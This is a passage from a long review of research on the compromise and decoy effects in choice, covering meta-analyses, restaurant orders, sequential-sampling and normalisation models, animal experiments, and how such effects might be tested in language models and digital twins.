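The last result counts against the idea that the middle option is a shortcut, and so do Simonson's recordings of 21 students thinking aloud. When students chose a middle option, 71% of their explanations were longer than the median, compared with 32% when they chose something else. They were also more likely to say that the decision was hard, and most justified their choice by the option's position. The effect of time pressure doesn't show which of the three explanations is right, however, because comparing every pair of options, looking for reasons and worrying about one's tastes all take time. In a review described by UCLA Anderson Review, Simonson, Aner Sela and Sanjay Sood instead treat extremeness aversion as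 an ingrained habit. But if it were purely a habit, time pressure should weaken it less than the experiments suggest.

How well a model fits people's choices also may not show whether the compromise effect comes from rational inference or from a bias. Ran Kivetz and colleagues point out in *Extending Compromise Models* that their models capture the effect in either case.

The effect also creates a problem for economists who measure attitudes to risk. They often give people an ordered list of choices, such as between a gamble and each of a series of rising sums of money, and see where each person switches from the gamble to the money. *Controlling for the Compromise Effect* reports that people tend to switch near the middle of such lists, strongly enough to distort the estimates. A person can therefore seem more or less cautious depending on which sum is in the middle. The researchers correct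 for this by adding a penalty to their model that grows as the switching point moves away from the middle.

### The average over many experiments

*The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011) combined 83 comparisons of menus from 13 studies. After adjustment for differences in design, an option gained both relative and absolute share, on average, when it became the middle one. The relative gain confirms that the effect violates the constant-ratio rule.

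The absolute gain is harder to interpret because it was more likely when researchers compared two menus of three options than when they added an option to a pair, and only the second design tests regularity directly. Neumann and colleagues still conclude that the compromise effect can violate regularity, particularly for durable goods. These results fit Cai and Pleskac's finding that the effect on absolute share is weak, which leaves much less room for violations than the relative shares alone would suggest.

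Price affected the results, as polarisation predicts. Relative gains tended to be smaller when people traded price against quality, and larger when the added option was better and more expensive than the others rather than worse and cheaper. Neumann and colleagues connect this to evidence that people are less averse to losing money in a purchase than to losing quality. They found no significant difference between undergraduates and other participants, or between experiments that used the same people twice and those that used separate groups.

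How far the extreme options were from the middle one did not matter either. This is compatible with the loss-aversion example, though it may seem odd if people dislike extremes. On the menu of three flats, X leads Y by four points however far Z lies beyond X, because moving Z outwards makes X and Y look worse by the same amount.

The same researchers later extended their analysis to 142 observations in *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016). Middle options were again more popular, but some choices of method changed the effect by up to three times its average size. The effect was stronger for durable and practical products, for options with more attributes, and for attributes described without numbers. The attraction effect, by contrast, usually fades when people have to judge pictures or descriptions. Recognising a dominated option may require precise comparisons, whereas people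 can tell without figures that a medium roast lies between a light and a dark one.

The 2016 analysis also found that the usual ways of measuring the effect can lead to contradictory conclusions. Some researchers measure absolute or relative share, while others count how often people choose the middle option. A high count may only mean that the middle option is a good one. It cannot show that anyone's choice changed unless the same option also appears as an extreme option in another menu.

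Most of these experiments used short menus. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people chose objectively more extreme options from larger menus. A larger menu is more likely to have several options near each end, so no single one stands out as extreme. This suggests that people avoid options that seem extreme compared with the rest of the menu, rather than particular levels of price or quality.

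### A restaurant's menus

Pinger and colleagues looked for the effect in the orders of a specialities restaurant in rural north-eastern Germany. They had bills for 88,113 main dishes from January 2002 to May 2009, and the 21 menus used in that period. Each menu had 24 to 30 main dishes in six categories, such as fish, steak and venison, and listed the dishes in each category from cheapest to most expensive.

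The cleanest evidence comes from nine occasions when the restaurant added one dish to the top or bottom of a category's price range and kept the prices and order of the others. The dish that had been at that end then had a neighbour on both sides. Here are two of the nine cases, with shares of the orders within the category:

| Menu | Orders | Cheapest dish | Second dish | Third dish | New, dearest dish |
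|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case with most orders, before | 4,265 | 27% | 46% | 27% | – |
| After | 5,367 | 25% | 37% | 29% | 10% |
| Case with largest gain, before | 192 | 25% | 56% | 19% | – |
| After | 492 | 9% | 25% | 24% | 42% |

In both cases, the third dish's share went up and the cheaper dishes lost customers, even though the third dish was closest in price to the new one and should have lost the most customers to it. Over the nine cases, the dish that stopped being the extreme gained an average of 8.4 percentage points relative to the dish at the opposite end. The 3000i camera had gained 22 points by the same measure, so the effect was much smaller than in the best-known experiment.

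Pinger and colleagues put the average gain in market share at about five percentage points. The changes in absolute share were smaller, averaging 1.6 points. Eight of the nine were rises, but only two were statistically significant, one of them only at the 10% level. The nine changes are more suggestive together, because under regularity none of these dishes should truly gain, and eight or more rises out of nine would happen by chance only about 2% of the time even if rises and falls were equally likely. But guests saw the old and new menus at different times, and their tastes may have changed with the season. The restaurant data therefore provide some evidence against regularity, though less than random assignment would.

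The researchers also analysed all the menu changes together. Being the most expensive dish in its category cut a dish's chance of being ordered by about 20%, roughly as much as a one-euro price rise. Being the cheapest had no significant effect in this analysis. The effects were stronger for fish and steak than for familiar, inexpensive food. In venison, the most expensive category, guests favoured the cheapest dish, which was still mid-priced for the menu as a whole. Diners may judge whether a dish's price is extreme by comparing it with the whole menu as well as with its category.

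The owner might have put popular dishes in the middle, although he said he based prices on costs and had never heard of the compromise effect. To check, Pinger and colleagues predicted each dish's position from its place on the previous menu and the outside temperature, since menus changed with the seasons. Using only these predicted positions, they still found that guests avoided the ends and favoured the middle. This method assumes that the weather affects orders only through the menu, which is doubtful if people want lighter food on hot days.

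The effect was significant for bills with several main dishes but not for bills with one. This difference could support Simonson's idea that people choose the middle option to avoid criticism, since companions hear what a guest orders. But only 7% of bills had a single main dish, so the estimate for them is imprecise, and some of those guests may have eaten with friends and paid separately.

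## How step-by-step comparison could produce the effects

Extremeness aversion describes which options people avoid, but not how they get from three sets of scores to a choice. Many psychologists think preference builds up during the decision. In their models, a person makes a series of small comparisons, each adding or removing a little support for an option, and chooses when one option has enough support. Most of these models therefore predict how long a decision takes as well as its outcome.

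The simplest version only counts wins. X = (8, 4) beats Y = (4, 8) on size and loses to it on location, so each flat wins one of the two comparisons. The table shows the effect of adding a third flat.

| Third flat | X wins | Y wins | Third flat wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | – |
| D = (7, 2), worse than X on both attributes | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Z = (12, 0), which makes X the middle option | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
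| S = (9, 3), which resembles X | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Suppose someone draws comparisons at random and chooses the first flat to win three comparisons. When only X and Y are available, each has a 50% chance. Adding D raises X's chance to 64%, while Y has a 29% chance and D has 7%. This violates regularity, even though the person's opinion of each score never changes. But counting wins produces no compromise effect, because all three flats win equally often when Z is added, and it produces no similarity effect either. A one-point win counts as much as an eight-point win, so explaining these effects requires something that responds to the distance between scores.

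### Counting with a sense of distance

Noguchi and Stewart (2018), in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, keep the counting but change which comparisons people make and which differences they notice. In their model, a person picks one score of one option to evaluate, and is more likely to pick a score that is close to others on the same attribute. If a is the score and b stands for each of the other scores, then

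chance of evaluating a ∝ sum over b of exp(−α × |a − b| / b).

She then compares a with one of the others. If a is worse, nothing happens. If a is better, and the gap between them is a fraction d of b, then a wins a point for its option with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−50 × (d − 0.1))).

An option with a 10% advantage therefore wins a comparison half the time, and one with a 20% advantage wins more than 99% of the time. She stops when the leading option's tally is far enough above the average tally. With Noguchi and Stewart's values, including α = 3, she stops after about two and a half comparisons on average.

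One example uses cars that differ in price and fuel efficiency. The target, a car that dominates the decoy, wins on average 2.2 of its four possible comparisons, while its competitor wins two and the decoy wins one. The person also evaluates the target more often than the competitor, because the decoy's scores are close to the target's. When two cars are almost identical, each wins only about 1.1 comparisons, because the differences between them are usually too small to count. The third, dissimilar car still wins two, which produces the similarity effect.

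The compromise effect comes entirely from how often the person evaluates each option. Suppose that, for the flats X, Y and Z, another flat's score four points away adds twice as much to a flat's chance of being evaluated as a score eight points away. X has two scores four points away, while Y and Z each have one four points away and one eight points away. She therefore evaluates X 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. Every flat wins half of its comparisons, so X gains points a third faster than Y or Z because she evaluates it more often.

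In the model, remembered scores enter the comparisons in the same way as scores on the menu. In one experiment that Noguchi and Stewart describe, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of 50p and a 15% chance of £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between 50p and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the bigger prize. In the model, this happens because £1.50 beats those remembered prices and 50p does not. The model also implies weaker context effects for people who know a product well, because they compare each option with many remembered ones as well as with those on the menu. Studies have found weaker attraction and compromise effects among such people.

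### Shifting attention and inhibition

The first model to produce all three effects came much earlier. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, describe a person whose attention jumps at random between attributes. At each moment, every option gets a valence, which is its score on the attribute she is attending to minus the average score of the other options. The valences for the menu with D are:

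| Attention on | X | Y | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | +2.5 | −3.5 | +1 |
| Location | −1 | +5 | −4 |
| Average | +0.75 | +0.75 | −1.5 |

The person's preference for each option is a running total of its valences, which fades a little at each step. Options also inhibit one another, and similar options do so more strongly. For X, the rule is

P_X(t + 1) = 0.94 × P_X(t) − s_XY × P_Y(t) − s_XD × P_D(t) + V_X(t + 1),

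where P is preference, V is valence and s is the strength of inhibition. Roe and colleagues set s at 0.025 for similar options and 0.001 for dissimilar ones. She chooses when a preference crosses a threshold, or takes whichever option is ahead when time runs out.

Without inhibition, the average preferences in this example would settle at 12.5 for X and Y and −25 for D, so the decoy would not help X. With inhibition, they settle at about 28 for X, 13 for Y and −37 for D. Because D's preference is negative, inhibition subtracts a negative number from X's preference, which raises it. Y is too far from D to benefit much. In one of Roe and colleagues' own calculations, a decoy raises the target's share from 50% to 69%.

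The similarity effect comes from shifts in attention, much as it does in elimination by aspects. Preference for both X and S rises when the person thinks about size, so they split the choices made then, while Y gets the choices made when the person thinks about location. In one example, an option chosen 55% of the time from a pair falls to 30% when a near-copy is added, and its rival is chosen 40% of the time.

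Inhibition also produces the compromise effect, though less obviously. X competes strongly with both Y and Z, which hardly compete with each other. When preference for X is low, preferences for Y and Z both tend to be high, so they split the choices, whereas X has little competition when preference for it is high. This requires some source of variation besides shifting attention between size and location. X's score on each attribute is exactly the average of the other two, so its valence is always zero, and if only attention varied, Y or Z would always be ahead of it.

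Roe and colleagues add the variation as random noise from less important attributes. The noise in their main compromise example has ten times the variance of the noise in their similarity example, and at that level the similarity effect disappears. They then tried 22 levels of noise with 22 levels of inhibition and found many combinations that gave all three effects, so the model does not need a different setting for each effect.

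### Loss aversion instead of a boost

Three years later, Usher and McClelland, in *Loss Aversion and Inhibition in Dynamical Models of Multialternative Choice*, objected to the way D helps X in this theory. They doubted that a suppressed option could boost its neighbour, because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. With many options to choose from, the suppressed ones would also excite one another. Noguchi and Stewart report a further objection, which Usher raised with Tsetsos and Chater in 2010. Adding an even worse decoy should boost D, which would then inhibit X and undo the attraction effect. Noguchi and Stewart knew of no experiment that had tested this.

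Usher and McClelland's alternative, the leaky competing accumulator, keeps the shifts in attention but replaces the boost with loss aversion. The person compares each option with every other one on the attribute she is attending to. An advantage of size x counts as z = ln(1 + x), and a disadvantage of the same size counts as −(z + z²). Adding these values and a constant of 0.75 gives the option's input, I. Its activation, A, then changes according to

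A(t + 1) = λ × A(t) + (1 − λ) × [I(t) − β × (sum of the other activations) + noise].

Here λ is 0.94 and β is the strength of inhibition, which is the same for every pair of options. Any activation that falls below zero goes back to zero. If 12 points on the flats' scales count as 1, the average inputs are:

| Menu | X | Y | Third flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.71 | 0.71 | – |
| With D | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
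| With Z | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

D raises the input of both main flats, but raises X's more because X has only advantages over D and no disadvantages. Z lowers both inputs, but lowers Y's more because Y has a large disadvantage in size.

Loss aversion works against the similarity effect because it penalises the dissimilar option. The similarity effect survives only if earlier evidence is gradually forgotten, so that recent thoughts about an attribute can briefly put the dissimilar option ahead. In one simulation, Usher and McClelland raised λ to 0.999, which means almost no forgetting, and the dissimilar option's share fell to 12%.

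They kept loss aversion partly because it explains choices that inhibition cannot. People choosing between a mug and a chocolate bar split 56% to 44%, but when an experimenter gave people one and offered to swap it for the other, 90% kept what they had, whichever it was. Inhibition between two objects works equally in both directions, so it does not favour the one a person already owns. Decision field theory can include an initial preference for the owned object, but this fades as the person deliberates.

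The two models also make opposite predictions about how the compromise effect changes as the extremes move away from the middle option. In Usher and McClelland's simulations of the accumulator model, loss aversion makes the extremes less attractive as they move away, and the middle option's share rises from 33% to 42%. In decision field theory, inhibition weakens with distance, so the effect should shrink. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt found in their combined analysis that this distance made no difference, which neither model predicts. Usher and McClelland proposed another test, in which a person picks an extreme option, learns at once that it is unavailable, and has to choose again quickly. Decision field theory predicts that she will usually take the other extreme, because preferences for the two extremes rise and fall together, while the accumulator model predicts that she will take the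 middle option.

### Weights that fall with distance

Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote argue in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice* that loss aversion is a poor explanation for these effects when nobody has anything to lose. They cite the experiments with rectangles and a set about crime, in which participants saw how strongly each of two eyewitnesses implicated three suspects, and judged who was most likely to be guilty. A suspect got 53% of choices when a decoy favoured him, while his main rival got 40%. In the similarity experiment, the figures were 51% and 31%. In the compromise experiment, the middle suspect got 48%, compared with 38% for an extreme one.

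Their model leaves out the moment-to-moment changes in attention. Each option gathers support at a steady rate that varies only from one decision to the next, and the first to reach a threshold wins. This makes the model much easier to fit to data than the earlier two, which need long simulations. The average rate for an option is

constant + sum of w(d) × d,

where d is its advantage over another option on one attribute, negative if it is a disadvantage, and the weight w falls as the difference grows. Disadvantages also count for more than advantages.

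If every point counted equally, X and Y would each beat D by three points. But X's advantages over D are small, one point and two points, so they keep most of their weight. Y has a large advantage over D in location and a smaller disadvantage in size, and the large advantage loses most of its weight. Support for X therefore accumulates faster.

The other two effects are harder to produce together. The next table shows which flat leads in a simplified version of the model, where disadvantages count double and the weight halves with either every point of difference or every eight points.

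| Third flat | Weight halves every point | Weight halves every eight points |
|---|---|---|
| D = (7, 2) | X leads by 1.7 | X leads by 3.7 |
| S = (9, 3) | Y leads by 0.3 | X leads by 2.3 |
| Z = (12, 0) | Y leads by 0.2 | X leads by 1.2 |

Both versions produce an attraction effect, but no single rate of decline in the weight produces both the similarity and compromise effects for these flats. The similarity effect requires a fast decline, which makes X's small disadvantage to S matter more than Y's large ones. The compromise effect requires a slow decline, so that the eight-point disadvantage to Z still counts against Y.

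In the full model, weights can fall at different rates for advantages and disadvantages, and scores are combined on a curved scale that values an option scoring 5 and 5 above one scoring 2 and 8. The curve helps a well-balanced middle option, but it could not help X against Y, because (8, 4) and (4, 8) are equally unbalanced. Noguchi and Stewart say the model accounts for the three effects through a fine balance between weights. They cite a 2015 critique by Tsetsos, Chater and Usher, which found that small changes to the options' scores could reverse the attraction effect for every reasonable setting of the model.

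### Divisive normalisation in neurons

Another kind of model starts from how neurons represent value. Neuroscientists have found that many neurons respond less to a stimulus when others nearby are also active, as if the brain divided each response by the total. Applied to choice, this is called divisive normalisation. The neural response to option i is

r_i = K × v_i / (σ + sum of the values of all the options),

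where v is value, K is the maximum response and σ is a constant. Suppose that K is 100, σ is 1, and the two best snacks on a tray are worth 10 and 9. If a third snack is worth 1, the responses to the best two differ by 4.8. If the third is worth 8, they differ by only 3.6. With the same amount of random noise in both cases, a person should confuse the best two more often when the third is good.

Spektor and colleagues review experiments in which people rated foods and then chose among three. One study found that people were less likely to choose the best food when they had rated the worst of the three more highly. A later attempt to replicate this finding failed, another experiment in a similar setting found the reverse, and researchers still dispute the result.

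Even if the effect is real, dividing every value by the same total can blur the ranking but cannot reverse it. Normalising each attribute separately can reverse the ranking, but not always in the right direction. If D joins X and Y, the size scores add up to 19 and the location scores to 14. Dividing each score by its attribute's total and adding the results gives X 0.71 and Y 0.78, so the decoy puts its target, X, behind Y. The same calculation with S in place of D also puts Y ahead, which is the similarity effect.

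In 2012, Alireza Soltani and others published a range-normalisation model based on how neurons adapt to the range of values they receive. If the brain divides each attribute by its range on the menu, adding D helps X by widening the range of location, as in the earlier range explanation. But adding Z widens both ranges equally and leaves X and Y tied, so this calculation produces no compromise effect. The result depends on what the brain divides by, which the general idea of normalisation does not specify.

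### Eye movements and decision times

All these models except the simpler forms of normalisation can produce an attraction effect, so choice shares alone are a weak test. In an earlier experiment, Noguchi and Stewart recorded where people looked. People tended to look back and forth between two options on a single attribute before making another comparison. They did this most often with the most similar options: the target and its decoy, the middle option and each extreme, or the two near-copies. This supports the idea that people compare options in pairs, whereas decision field theory compares each option with the average of the others. But Noguchi and Stewart designed their model to fit these eye movements, so the match is not independent evidence for it.

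Eye movements also provide evidence about when people stop comparing options. In the last second or so before choosing, people look more and more at the option they are about to take. If looking at an option adds support for it, a person who stops when one option is far enough ahead needs a run of glances at that option, while a person who stops when an option's support reaches a fixed total could do so after almost any pattern of glances. In simulations by Timothy Mullett and Stewart, only the rule that requires a lead produced both the increase in looking and the usual spread of decision times, in which most decisions are quick and a few take much longer. This result counts against Trueblood and colleagues' model, in which an option wins by reaching a fixed total.

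The accumulator models' best prediction was about timing. In Usher and McClelland's simulations, the decoy at first takes choices from its target, and the target overtakes the competitor after about ten steps. The middle option overtakes the extremes after about 30 steps. That order matches the eight experiments described earlier, in which people chose at their own pace and only their slower decisions showed the attraction effect. Spektor and colleagues report that the compromise effect followed a similar course but appeared later.

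Decision field theory and Trueblood and colleagues' model both imply that the similarity effect grows with deliberation. An experiment with deadlines confirmed this, but when people set their own pace, their fastest choices showed a similarity effect and their slower ones showed the reverse. The models do not distinguish between stopping at a deadline and deciding for oneself when to stop, but the difference may matter. When people set their own pace, the slow choices are mostly the ones they found hard, whereas under a generous deadline everyone makes slow choices.

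### All three effects in one person

Researchers have usually judged a model by whether it can produce all three effects with one set of parameter values. Individual people may not show all three, however, since those who show strong attraction and compromise effects tend to show a weak similarity effect or none. All three can still appear in a group's combined choices even if few of its members show them all.

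Several models can explain these differences by varying one quantity from person to person. In decision field theory, stronger inhibition increases the attraction and compromise effects and weakens the similarity effect. In decision by sampling, people who concentrate more on similar options (a higher α) show the same pattern. The correlations therefore support a common cause, but they are not enough to identify it.

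To compare the models directly, Noguchi and Stewart recruited 503 people online and asked each to make eight choices among products such as mouthwash, light bulbs and exercise classes. They excluded 150 who had chosen an obviously inferior option in a check question. As a group, the remaining 353 showed all three effects. Decision field theory predicted the attraction effect well but underestimated the other two. The ballistic accumulator and decision by sampling predicted the compromise effect well but underestimated the attraction effect. Overall, the three models were equally good at predicting new choices.

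Noguchi and Stewart prefer decision by sampling because it explains more of the other findings, including the influence of earlier choices and of remembered prices. It does not explain why people keep a mug they already own, or polarisation, in which people avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price. Roe and colleagues can produce polarisation by making inhibition stronger on one side of the middle option, but their theory does not predict which side. Decision by sampling can predict that an unavailable, superior option makes people more likely to choose the one it resembles, but only with a higher α than its other predictions use.

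### The same numbers in a different table

The strongest evidence against the models in this section comes from table layout. As described earlier, switching a table's rows and columns can weaken or reverse context effects, but every model here uses only the scores. X is (8, 4) whether its scores appear side by side or one above the other, so the models make the same prediction for both layouts.

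The layout findings are not entirely consistent either. Noguchi and Stewart's participants saw each product in its own column and still showed the usual attraction and compromise effects, unlike participants who saw that arrangement in Cataldo and Cohen's experiments. Noguchi and Stewart also randomized the order of the products and attributes, and used different products from Cataldo and Cohen, so layout probably interacts with an unidentified factor.

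One possible repair is to let the layout determine which comparisons people make. If prices are in a single column, people may compare prices more often. Decision by sampling could easily include such a rule because it already specifies the probability of each comparison. But if researchers set these probabilities after seeing the results, the model could explain almost any reversal, so the rule would have to be based on separate evidence, such as eye movements recorded with both kinds of table.

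Spektor and colleagues propose a more basic change, based on their idea that context effects depend on how precisely people perceive the options. They think a model should also describe how a person forms a mental picture of the options and how that picture sharpens over time. The existing equations could then use this picture as input instead of the numbers the experimenter chose.

The proposal makes testable predictions. If people see the options only vaguely, moving the decoy further from its target should restore the attraction effect, because they would then notice that the decoy is worse. If an added option lies between X and Y but very close to X, people with a vague picture would treat it as another version of X, and it would take choices from X, while people with a precise picture would see it as a compromise and prefer it to both X and Y.

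However, precision alone probably does not explain the layout results. In the self-paced experiments, changing the table made the effects stronger or weaker overall but did not change how they developed over time. If a poor layout only made people slower to form a precise representation of the options, it should have delayed the effects. A model of representation would therefore also have to specify which relations between the options a given table makes easy to see.

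## The same tests on animals and on language models

If context effects come from comparing options step by step, they should not depend on language or reputation. Animals provide a test, because a frog does not have to justify its choice to anyone and no seller has selected its options. If animals show the same effects, the search for good reasons that Simonson described cannot be the whole cause, although it may still strengthen the effects in people. A failure to find the effects in animals is harder to interpret, because animals have to learn about most options by trying them, and people who learn that way also show weaker or reversed attraction effects.

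### Frogs, slime mould and bees

The female túngara frogs described earlier preferred call B to call A until Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan added call C. The calls differed in how attractive they sounded and how often they repeated. B played every second, A every two seconds and C every four. Lea and Ryan measured the appeal of each trait in trials with 78 females, then gave the faster calls the less attractive sounds.

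Natenzon's *Comment on "Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs"* (2015) reproduces the sample sizes: 118 females heard only A and B, 40 could also choose C, and 79 heard C from a ceiling speaker they could not reach. A's share was about two standard errors higher when C was available than when females heard only A and B, and more than three higher when C was out of reach. The out-of-reach result is therefore stronger evidence against fixed rankings.

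Lea and Ryan called C a decoy, but A lay between B and C on both traits, so the result may be closer to a compromise effect than to an attraction effect. In UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (2015), Lea suggested that females might follow a simple rule such as avoiding the extreme option.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no brain. It usually touches every food source nearby, then moves to one or divides itself among several. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes how Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave it a choice between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal under bright light, which damages it. They also tested the effect of a third food. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved moulds chose the better-liked of two foods much more often when there was a third they liked even less. This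 increase violates regularity. Divisive normalisation in neurons cannot explain it, because the mould has no neurons.

Bees show why the choice of measure matters. In *Economic foraging in a floral marketplace* (2024), Hemingway, DeVore and Muth tested 55 bumblebees on artificial flowers:

| Flower | Sugar in the nectar | Visits that find nectar |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 30% | 100% |
| Sweet | 50% | 50% |
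| Decoy for the reliable flower | 20% | 75% |
| Decoy for the sweet flower | 40% | 25% |

The first decoy raised the reliable flower's share of visits relative to the sweet flower's, but the second decoy had no significant effect. With the first decoy present, the reliable flower's share of all visits fell slightly because the bees also visited the decoy. The bees therefore violated the constant-ratio rule but not regularity.

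A second experiment varied one attribute at a time. Bees that saw an added flower with 20% sugar were more likely to choose 30% nectar over 50% nectar than bees that did not. Adding a flower that was rarely full did not make bees more likely to choose one that was full moderately often. Hemingway and colleagues suggest that bees compare sugar more readily because they taste it within milliseconds, whereas judging how often a flower is full takes several visits.

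*Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, an earlier and widely cited paper by Shafir, Waite and Smith, reported context effects in both species. Armand, Herrnberger and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, accept the result for the jays but not for the honeybees. The honeybees' relative preference shifted only because the decoy took more visits from the competitor than from the target.

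Armand and colleagues also trained 92 bumblebees on two equally rewarding flower heads, one blue and one purple. For 61 of the bees, one head also had two yellow flowers that held only water. The bees soon avoided the yellow flowers, but were no more likely to go first to the head that had carried them. This is weak evidence against the usual attraction effect, because the yellow flowers were worse than both alternatives. Armand and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a classical test with an asymmetrically dominated decoy.

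The only true decoy effect they recognise in insects comes from an experiment on ants by Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt. Individual ants chose between a bright nest with a small entrance and a dark nest with a large entrance, and shifted towards whichever was better than a decoy nest they had visited. Whole colonies did not shift. However, each decoy treatment included only 12 or 14 ants.

### Hunger and training

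A researcher can tell a person what each option offers, but a bird has to sample the options and eat what it gets. Adding a decoy can therefore change how hungry the bird is, and the bird may reasonably choose differently as a result.

*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) separated the two causes in starlings. The birds chose between a larger portion of food after a longer delay and a smaller portion after a shorter one. Both options gave half a unit of food per second of delay, and each of two decoys gave a quarter. But the birds also waited 60 seconds between feeding opportunities, so portion size affected total intake more than the delay did. Birds trained with the large-portion decoy ate more than birds trained with the short-delay decoy.

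The researchers first left out the decoys and used extra food to imitate this difference in intake. The birds preferred the larger portion more strongly when they had eaten less. The researchers then trained two groups of six starlings with the decoys, and equalised intake in only one group. Comparing choices across the two training conditions produced apparent violations of both regularity and the constant-ratio rule in the other group, but not in the group with equal intake. When training was the same, neither group's choices differed significantly with and without the decoy. With six birds per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but hunger alone was enough to produce what looked like a decoy effect.

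Schuck-Paim and colleagues think hunger may also explain a result with hummingbirds. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002), Bateson, Healy and Hurly offered artificial flowers with these contents:

- target: 15 microlitres of 40% sucrose
- competitor: 45 microlitres of 30% sucrose
- decoy: 10 microlitres of 35% sucrose

Six birds increased their absolute preference for the competitor, although the decoy was worse than the target on both attributes. An attraction effect would have favoured the target. The decoy supplied energy more slowly than the other two flowers, so birds that spent about a fifth of their visits on it probably took in less energy overall. They may then have favoured the competitor because it supplied energy fastest. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animal choice, and they call for further checks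 on the hummingbird data.

### Monkeys and rectangles

Experiments can avoid this problem by mixing trials with and without decoys in the same session. Parrish, Evans and Beran (2015) tested seven adult males this way in *Rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta) exhibit the decoy effect*. The monkeys used a joystick to pick the largest rectangle on a screen. A correct choice earned a food pellet, and a mistake led to a 20-second pause. One of the two main rectangles was tall and the other wide. On 30% of trials, the computer added a decoy with the same orientation as one of them but sides 75% as long.

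The monkeys chose the decoy on at most 1% of trials. The table shows how often they chose correctly in the second, harder experiment, averaged over the seven animals.

| How much larger the correct rectangle was | No decoy | Decoy resembled the correct one | Decoy resembled the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6% | 59% | 65% | 54% |
| 9–12% | 71% | 74% | 64% |
| 16–19% | 79% | 83% | 73% |
| 22–25% | 85% | 90% | 81% |

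Each rectangle gained share when the decoy resembled it. Since the monkeys almost never chose the decoy, these are gains in absolute share, which regularity rules out. The monkeys were also fastest to choose correctly when the decoy resembled the right answer and slowest when it resembled the wrong one. Neither hunger nor a wish to justify the choice can easily explain this pattern.

It is less clear how general the effect is. In *Puzzling Failure to Replicate the Decoy Effect* (2025), Ibarra and Gaurav Suri gave the macaques' task to 50 people for 400 trials each. The total of 20,000 trials was almost as many as the macaques' 21,000 in the harder experiment. People showed no reliable decoy effect. They did better on the hardest trials when a decoy was present, but took longer to respond. Ibarra and Suri suspected that wide spacing had made people less likely to group the decoy with its target.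 They did not vary the spacing, so this is a guess, but it fits earlier evidence that layout affects how people judge rectangles.

Results from other monkey experiments are mixed too. *Context-effect bias in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.)* reports that Parrish and colleagues later found no substantial attraction effect when macaques chose by preference instead of size, and that Cohen and Santos found none in capuchins choosing by value. In *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making*, however, decoys increased capuchins' preference for the target food even when the monkeys could not choose the decoy, whether the decoy was worse or better than the target. The result for better decoys counts against the model of Howes and colleagues, in which a better but unavailable option should make the target less attractive.

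### Why the effects need not harm an animal

Natural selection should remove a way of choosing that regularly leads to worse mates or less food, but a reversal on one menu does not show that the underlying rule leads to worse outcomes overall. For example, a larger meal is better than a smaller one for any starling, but the difference matters more to a hungry starling, so it should avoid the smaller meal more consistently.

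Natenzon makes a different argument for the frogs, based on the Monty Hall game. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. Frogs that always switched would win two-thirds of the time, twice as often as frogs that never switched. Evolution could therefore favour any habit that matches the correct use of evidence, even in animals that cannot calculate. In Natenzon's model, that use of evidence is correct if the males are a random draw from the population. Lea and Ryan's calls were not drawn at random, so the same habit could mislead the females in the laboratory.

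If B was the best mate, adding C made females choose worse mates more often, since it more than halved B's share. But the only evidence that B was best is that females chose it from pairs, and the experiment could not measure the effect on offspring because the males were loudspeakers. Lea also points out that females face predators and have to choose quickly, so a simple rule may be better for them even if it sometimes leads to mistakes.

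Decoys that resembled the correct rectangle raised the macaques' accuracy by three to six percentage points, and decoys that resembled the wrong one lowered it by four to seven. The bias would therefore reduce overall accuracy only slightly for an animal that met both kinds equally often.

### Language models

Language models have no hunger or reputation, and a researcher can give a model the same menu thousands of times without letting it remember earlier answers. The researcher can then estimate one chooser's probabilities directly, without pooling people who have different tastes. But models learn from human writing, which includes advertisements, product reviews and accounts of decoy experiments, so a model that picks *The Economist*'s combined subscription may be repeating a famous result.

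The order of the options in the prompt could also produce an apparent context effect if a model favours the middle of a list or the option next to the decoy. Randomising the order would remove that bias. Invented products with unfamiliar attributes would make recall less likely. If the model still favoured X with one decoy and Y with the mirror-image decoy, it would probably be responding to comparisons between the options. Even then, it might have learned from human text to favour options that dominate others, so the result would not show that it compares options the way people or macaques do.

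Researchers can test how closely language models follow human choices by using *digital twins*, models set up to answer as particular people would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. Each twin was given its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, including 48 from experiments on heuristics and biases. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model without personal information and 0.629 for random answers.

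Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied too little from person to person and were "hyper-rational". Both faults could matter for context effects, since people differ consistently in how they respond to a third option. These overall scores measure agreement on individual questions, but a test for context effects has to measure how answers change between menus. A twin could match most of a person's answers and still not switch when a decoy appears. In an earlier study, twins built from the same data reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people.

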